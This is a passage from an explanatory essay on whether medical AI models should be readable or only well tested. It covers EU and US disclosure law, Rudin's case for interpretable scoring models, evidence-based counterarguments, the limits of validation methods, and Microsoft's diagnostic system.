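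This might not require much. For the two-sign sepsis model, "With normal blood pressure, the model would put your risk at 20%" is an explanation of the kind the Court described, and a company can give it even if the model is opaque. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

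Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, but it applies only to systems listed in the Act. These include AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits and healthcare services, prices health insurance or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Ordinary diagnostic software, which the Act regulates as a medical device, is not listed, so a patient could not use Article 86 to question a copilot's diagnosis.

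The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems on the list until 2 December 2027. Since the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, people probably won't be able to rely on it until then.

American law mostly gives information to clinicians. Under a 2016 statute, decision-support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. Software that fails this condition can still be sold, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the condition, can regulate it as a device. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption.

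For a copilot built on a language model, the "basis" could be the guideline and the test results that support its advice. The condition gives the patient no right to see either. It doesn't help Magnuson either, because the same statute's definition of a device excludes software that determines eligibility for health benefits.

Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required companies that sell certified health records systems to let users see 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including its inputs, intended use, known risks and test performance. A doctor could use these facts to tell a patient what a sepsis model predicts and how often it is wrong, but not to explain the patient's own score. In December 2025, the health department proposed abolishing these disclosures because it wanted to reduce the burden on software companies.

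## Whether a model should be readable or only well tested

A doctor can justify relying on a model in two ways. She can follow its calculation and find nothing wrong with it, as with the NEWS2 chart, or she can have good evidence that it is usually right about patients like hers. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that models for high-stakes decisions should be readable wherever possible. Other writers think good evidence is enough, since doctors have long used treatments whose workings nobody understood.

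### Rudin's argument

Many post-hoc explanations are simpler models that imitate the black box. Rudin points out that if the imitation matched the black box for every patient, a hospital could use the imitation instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some patients. If it is wrong for one in ten, a doctor cannot tell whether her patient is among them, so she has less reason to trust any of the explanations.

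A simpler model that imitates a black box can also predict its outputs accurately while relying on different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear imitation of a nonlinear model can give weight to race even if the original never used it.

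Rudin's other main claim is that readable models often lose no accuracy, at least when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results to find and correct faults in the data. Its most accurate models were small and readable.

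Rudin concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

The argument about imitations doesn't apply to exact answers to narrow questions. Rudin separately objects to relying on such answers because people often need to combine a prediction with information the model wasn't given.

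Suppose the man on the ward takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and his pulse is 85 instead of 112. NEWS2 gives no points for a pulse of 85, so his total is 5 rather than 7. His doctor can see that the drug may have lowered his score by two points. With a tree ensemble, she can't tell how much to add, because she doesn't know how far the other inputs already make up for the slower pulse. Software that let her enter a pulse of 112 and see the new score would give her part of the answer.

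### A readable score that a computer wrote

People chose the points on the NEWS2 chart, but a computer can also produce a chart of this kind. Rudin gives an example from a program called RiskSLIM, which predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more previous arrests | +1 |
| Previous arrests above a higher cut-off | +1 |
| A previous arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
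| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The logistic formula 1/(1 + e¹⁻ˢ) gives the risk for a total of s. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50.0%, 2 means 73.1%, 3 means 88.1% and 4 means 95.3%.

The program assigns each feature in the data a whole number of points from −10 to 10. It looks for the combination that minimises the average prediction loss plus a fixed penalty for each feature with a nonzero score. This is much harder than training a model with unrestricted coefficients, because the program cannot adjust the numbers a little at a time. Building such a score by hand is also hard, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying.

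A reader can find faults in the resulting model without any training in machine learning. A man with two previous arrests, neither for breaking an ordinance, has a predicted risk of 73.1% if he leaves prison the day before his 25th birthday and 50.0% if he leaves the day after. Being two days older doesn't make him safer, and a parole board can see this fault and allow for it.

A short list of inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% of forms with five entries. Hospital software often copies its inputs from the patient's record, which avoids retyping but carries over any mistakes already there.

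### What readability costs in accuracy

The evidence for Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tabular data. In a 2018 competition to predict who would default on credit, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but readable models did equally well. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This is weaker evidence, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if it were not secret. A proprietary questionnaire like this is also easier to match than the best machine learning. But in the pneumonia study, the readable model with curves matched the best unreadable one.

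Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. On many datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well. She calls these the Rashomon set, and argues that a larger and more varied set is more likely to include a readable model. She presents this as a conjecture, and it gives less reason to expect a readable model for tasks where only one kind of model performs well.

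These comparisons date from 2019 or earlier. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) cites more recent work in which readable or causal models matched the best available ones, but these examples do not show how often that happens.

A hospital that insists on a scoring chart such as NEWS can miss deteriorations that a less readable model would catch. In a comparison of early warning scores at Yale, the tree ensemble eCARTv5, at the higher thresholds, produced alerts in fewer stays than NEWS but caught about 1,470 more of the 16,693 deteriorations.

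However, NEWS uses seven observations and eCARTv5 uses 97 inputs, so some of that difference comes from the extra information. A fairer test would compare eCARTv5 with a readable model trained on the same 97 inputs. That model might not stay readable, though, because research cited by Rudin suggests that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

A short list of columns doesn't help with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network matches the head to one stored example and the throat to another, then adds up the weighted similarities. That sum determines the answer, so the matches shown on the screen are part of the real calculation. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes the researchers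 built them from. But, as with software that retrieves similar past cases, a neural network still determines what counts as similar, and nobody can read that step.

The claim is weakest for free text. The records in the New York project included handwritten-style repair notes and other documents, which the team could turn into meaningful columns because it knew what it wanted to predict. A medical copilot has to respond to whatever a doctor types about any illness. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) mentions diagnostic programs from as early as 1968 that used explicit probabilities to choose the next test. Some performed as well as experts in narrow fields such as kidney disease, but experts had to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases, and this work kept the programs from spreading. Language models avoid that work by learning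 from text, but they are opaque.

### Relying on evidence alone

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demands for explanation in medicine may be misplaced. As Mattioli and Pelillo describe his argument, doctors often succeed without a sound theory of cause and effect by relying on associations that research has confirmed, as with lithium and paracetamol. London would put accuracy first, because insisting on explanations could make models worse and delay ones that would help patients.

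Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor has good reason to accept a model's result, even without following the calculation, if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. She can judge its reliability from how the developers tested the model, how stable its results are, what experts know about the problem, and how earlier systems of the same kind performed.

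Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains that supporters of relying on evidence point to drugs that passed randomised trials. That is a high standard, and most medical models have only been shown to be accurate on past records. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, conclude from their literature review that most systems with high accuracy on past cases have not brought equivalent benefits in use. Anyone who takes the comparison with drugs seriously should therefore object to many of the black boxes now in hospitals, because nobody has tested them as strictly as a drug.

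### When a good record misleads

A model can be reliable in one hospital and unreliable in the next. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from a particular type of machine. Its accuracy could fall in a hospital that labels its images differently. A paracetamol tablet contains the same molecule everywhere, but a model's accuracy depends on local equipment and record-keeping. Local testing is a good answer to this objection, as long as hospitals repeat the tests when their equipment or patients change.

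Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model works for an unusual patient. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients overall but only 50% of those with a rare combination of illnesses, who make up 2% of the total. It would be right about 90.8% of everyone else, so the rare group lowers the overall figure by less than one percentage point. A test on 1,000 patients would include about 20 from the rare group. If the model got 10 of them right, its true accuracy for the group could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

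Drug trials have the same weakness, and doctors manage by using what they know about the patient. A readable model can help them do this if the reason the patient is unusual is relevant to the model's calculation, as with the beta-blocker. If nobody knows that the patient's combination of illnesses matters, reading the model won't help.

Companies also control much of the evidence about their own products. In Rudin's view, secrecy lets a company profit from a black box without answering for individual mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it as dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why. But independent testing can correct a company's account of a secret model, as it did with version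 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

A more general reply is that doctors are partly black boxes too. Zohny notes that patients trust them anyway because of their training, their professional standards and their willingness to explain themselves when asked. In the study of Google's AMIE, reviewers compared care plans without knowing who had written each one and without seeing inside the network or the doctor's brain. They preferred AMIE's plan in 42% of cases and the human doctor's in 8%.

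It is fair to say that a readable calculation is a stricter standard than any doctor meets. But different doctors tend to make different mistakes, which gives colleagues a chance to catch them, whereas a widely used model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals. A doctor can also lose her licence. On the other hand, a hospital can test a model on thousands of past patients before using it, which it could hardly do with a new doctor.

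### Decisions that need a reason

Holm accepts that good test results can sometimes justify deferring to an opaque model, but he argues that they are not enough when a doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In his example, taken from Bjerring and Busch, a model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the model is usually right, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than the alternatives.

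How much Holm's requirement matters therefore depends on the decision. It matters little for a sepsis alert that prompts a blood test, since few patients would want to discuss how the alert arose. It matters much more for a mastectomy, although the reason need not come from the model, just as it need not for the man choosing a treatment for prostate cancer.

Holm also defends post-hoc explanations against Rudin's charge that they must be wrong. The ideal gas law falsely treats gas molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it still helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. A simplified account of a neural network might be useful in the same way.

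Engineers know that the gas law works poorly at high pressure and switch to another formula there, but a doctor looking at a heat map has no similar guide to when the map fails. Holm acknowledges that researchers have yet to produce explanations that meet the standard of well-tested scientific models.

London's critics want more than a readable calculation. Mattioli and Pelillo report that Boge and Mosig think a medical explanation should include a hypothesis about causes that a test could refute. Many readable models would not meet this requirement. For example, doctors had to supply the cause behind the asthma rule themselves. Reading a model can reveal a suspicious pattern, but other evidence is needed to establish its cause.

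### What each kind of test can miss

In outside validation, independent researchers test a finished model on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data. This can reveal that the model depends on patterns specific to the training hospitals, and can correct a company's optimistic figures. It misses errors that the hospitals share, and probably would have missed the asthma rule.

A hospital can also run a model silently, scoring current patients without showing the results to the staff treating them. Mass General Brigham did this with version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. A silent run can reveal problems, such as laboratory results that arrive too late to be useful, without affecting anyone's care. It cannot show how staff will respond to the model. For example, it would not have revealed that tired emergency doctors would stop clicking on an accurate AI tool, as they did in a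 trial summarised in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026).

Randomised trials measure the combined effect of a model and the people who use it. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. Nobody had to understand how the AI reached its results to measure this effect. However, finding more cancers does not always save more lives, because some would never have caused harm.

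Trials can easily miss rare harms. If a copilot raised the rate of a serious complication from 1 to 2 in 1,000, a trial would need about 47,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The AI Consult trial had 9,691. Trials are also slow. By the time the AI Consult results came out in 2026, much newer language models had replaced the one tested.

Monitoring a model after release can detect later changes, such as a new laboratory machine or a different mix of patients. But when staff prevent harm by acting on the model's alerts, they also change the records used to monitor it. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and extra care prevents 15 of those 40 from deteriorating. The records will show 25 correct alerts instead of 40, so the model will seem to have got worse. If the developers retrain it on those records, it may learn that such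 patients are safe, the same error as in the asthma case.

Monitoring can also miss errors that occur when a model fails to flag a problem. Karraz and Shahin hypothesize that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, whether or not they know how often the model misses cases. They call this "AI Omission Trust" and have not yet tested the idea. Their example is software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. If a radiologist misses a nodule because the software found nothing, the incident report will record a human oversight and may not mention the software.

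Checking a sample of the scans that the software cleared would help, but the sample has to be large. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans show a nodule and the software misses 10 of them. Those 10 are among thousands of cleared scans, so a hospital that rechecked 500 cleared scans at random would more likely than not find none of the 10.

Developers can also let a model decline to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and declines the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. If it would have been right about 140 of those, it is right about 760 of the remaining 800, which raises its accuracy on the cases it answers from 90% to 95%. Someone still has to diagnose the 200 difficult patients. The 40 remaining mistakes reach the doctor with no warning, and she may check them less carefully because the model gave an answer. A rule that declines only when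 several networks disagree will miss the errors they share.

### What refusing opaque tools could cost

A study by Microsoft researchers, published in *Science* in October 2026, suggests how much patients might lose if hospitals refused opaque tools. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the figures:

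| Cases | Microsoft's system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

In the test described in the 2025 version of the study, the system or a physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then must ask questions, order tests and decide when to give a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. For a test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a result that fits the case. Another language model grades the final diagnosis using rules written by physicians.

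In Microsoft's system, one language model plays the roles of five doctors. They keep a list of the three most likely diagnoses, choose tests to distinguish between them, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to tests that are poor value and check the output. Their discussion is in plain English, but the network that generates it is as opaque as those behind other copilots.

The system correctly diagnosed about 47 more of every 100 of the complex cases than physicians with reference works did. If that advantage carried over to real patients, and doctors accepted the advice when it was right, refusing the system because it is opaque would leave many people without a correct diagnosis. That would be a serious harm to accept for the sake of readability, especially in clinics with no specialists to consult.

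The study leaves the real price uncertain. The physicians were generalists working alone, while a hospital would send many of these patients to a specialist or a team. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues acknowledged that none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless illness, so they could not measure false alarms.

False alarms could matter a great deal in an ordinary clinic. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients have a serious hidden disease. If the system detected 83% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would find about eight seriously ill patients and send about 50 healthy or mildly ill ones for needless tests.

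A score for the final diagnosis can also hide weaknesses in earlier steps. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which language models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses. A doctor needs that list to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model emergency cases from real patients' records, among other tests. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Its advantage is therefore less likely to be confined to puzzles from journals, but the result does not show what happens to patients when doctors use the model.

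Rudin's stricter rule might still allow Microsoft's system. It bans a black box only where a readable model performs equally well, and nobody has shown that a readable model can diagnose such a wide range of cases from a conversation. The rule would have more effect on sepsis or deterioration scores, which use a table of measurements, because a seller would have to show that its model was better than a readable one trained on the same data.

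An opaque suggestion is also less worrying when a doctor can confirm it before acting. In one of the simulated cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel of five, suspected a reaction to antibiotics and ordered a brain scan, among other tests. It reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked early on about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a laboratory test supported the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. A doctor could accept that diagnosis without knowing why the system asked the question. No such test can confirm in advance a prediction that a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, so she depends much more on the model's record.

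Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess and compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. If the study includes people with minor illnesses, it could provide the missing figures on false alarms.
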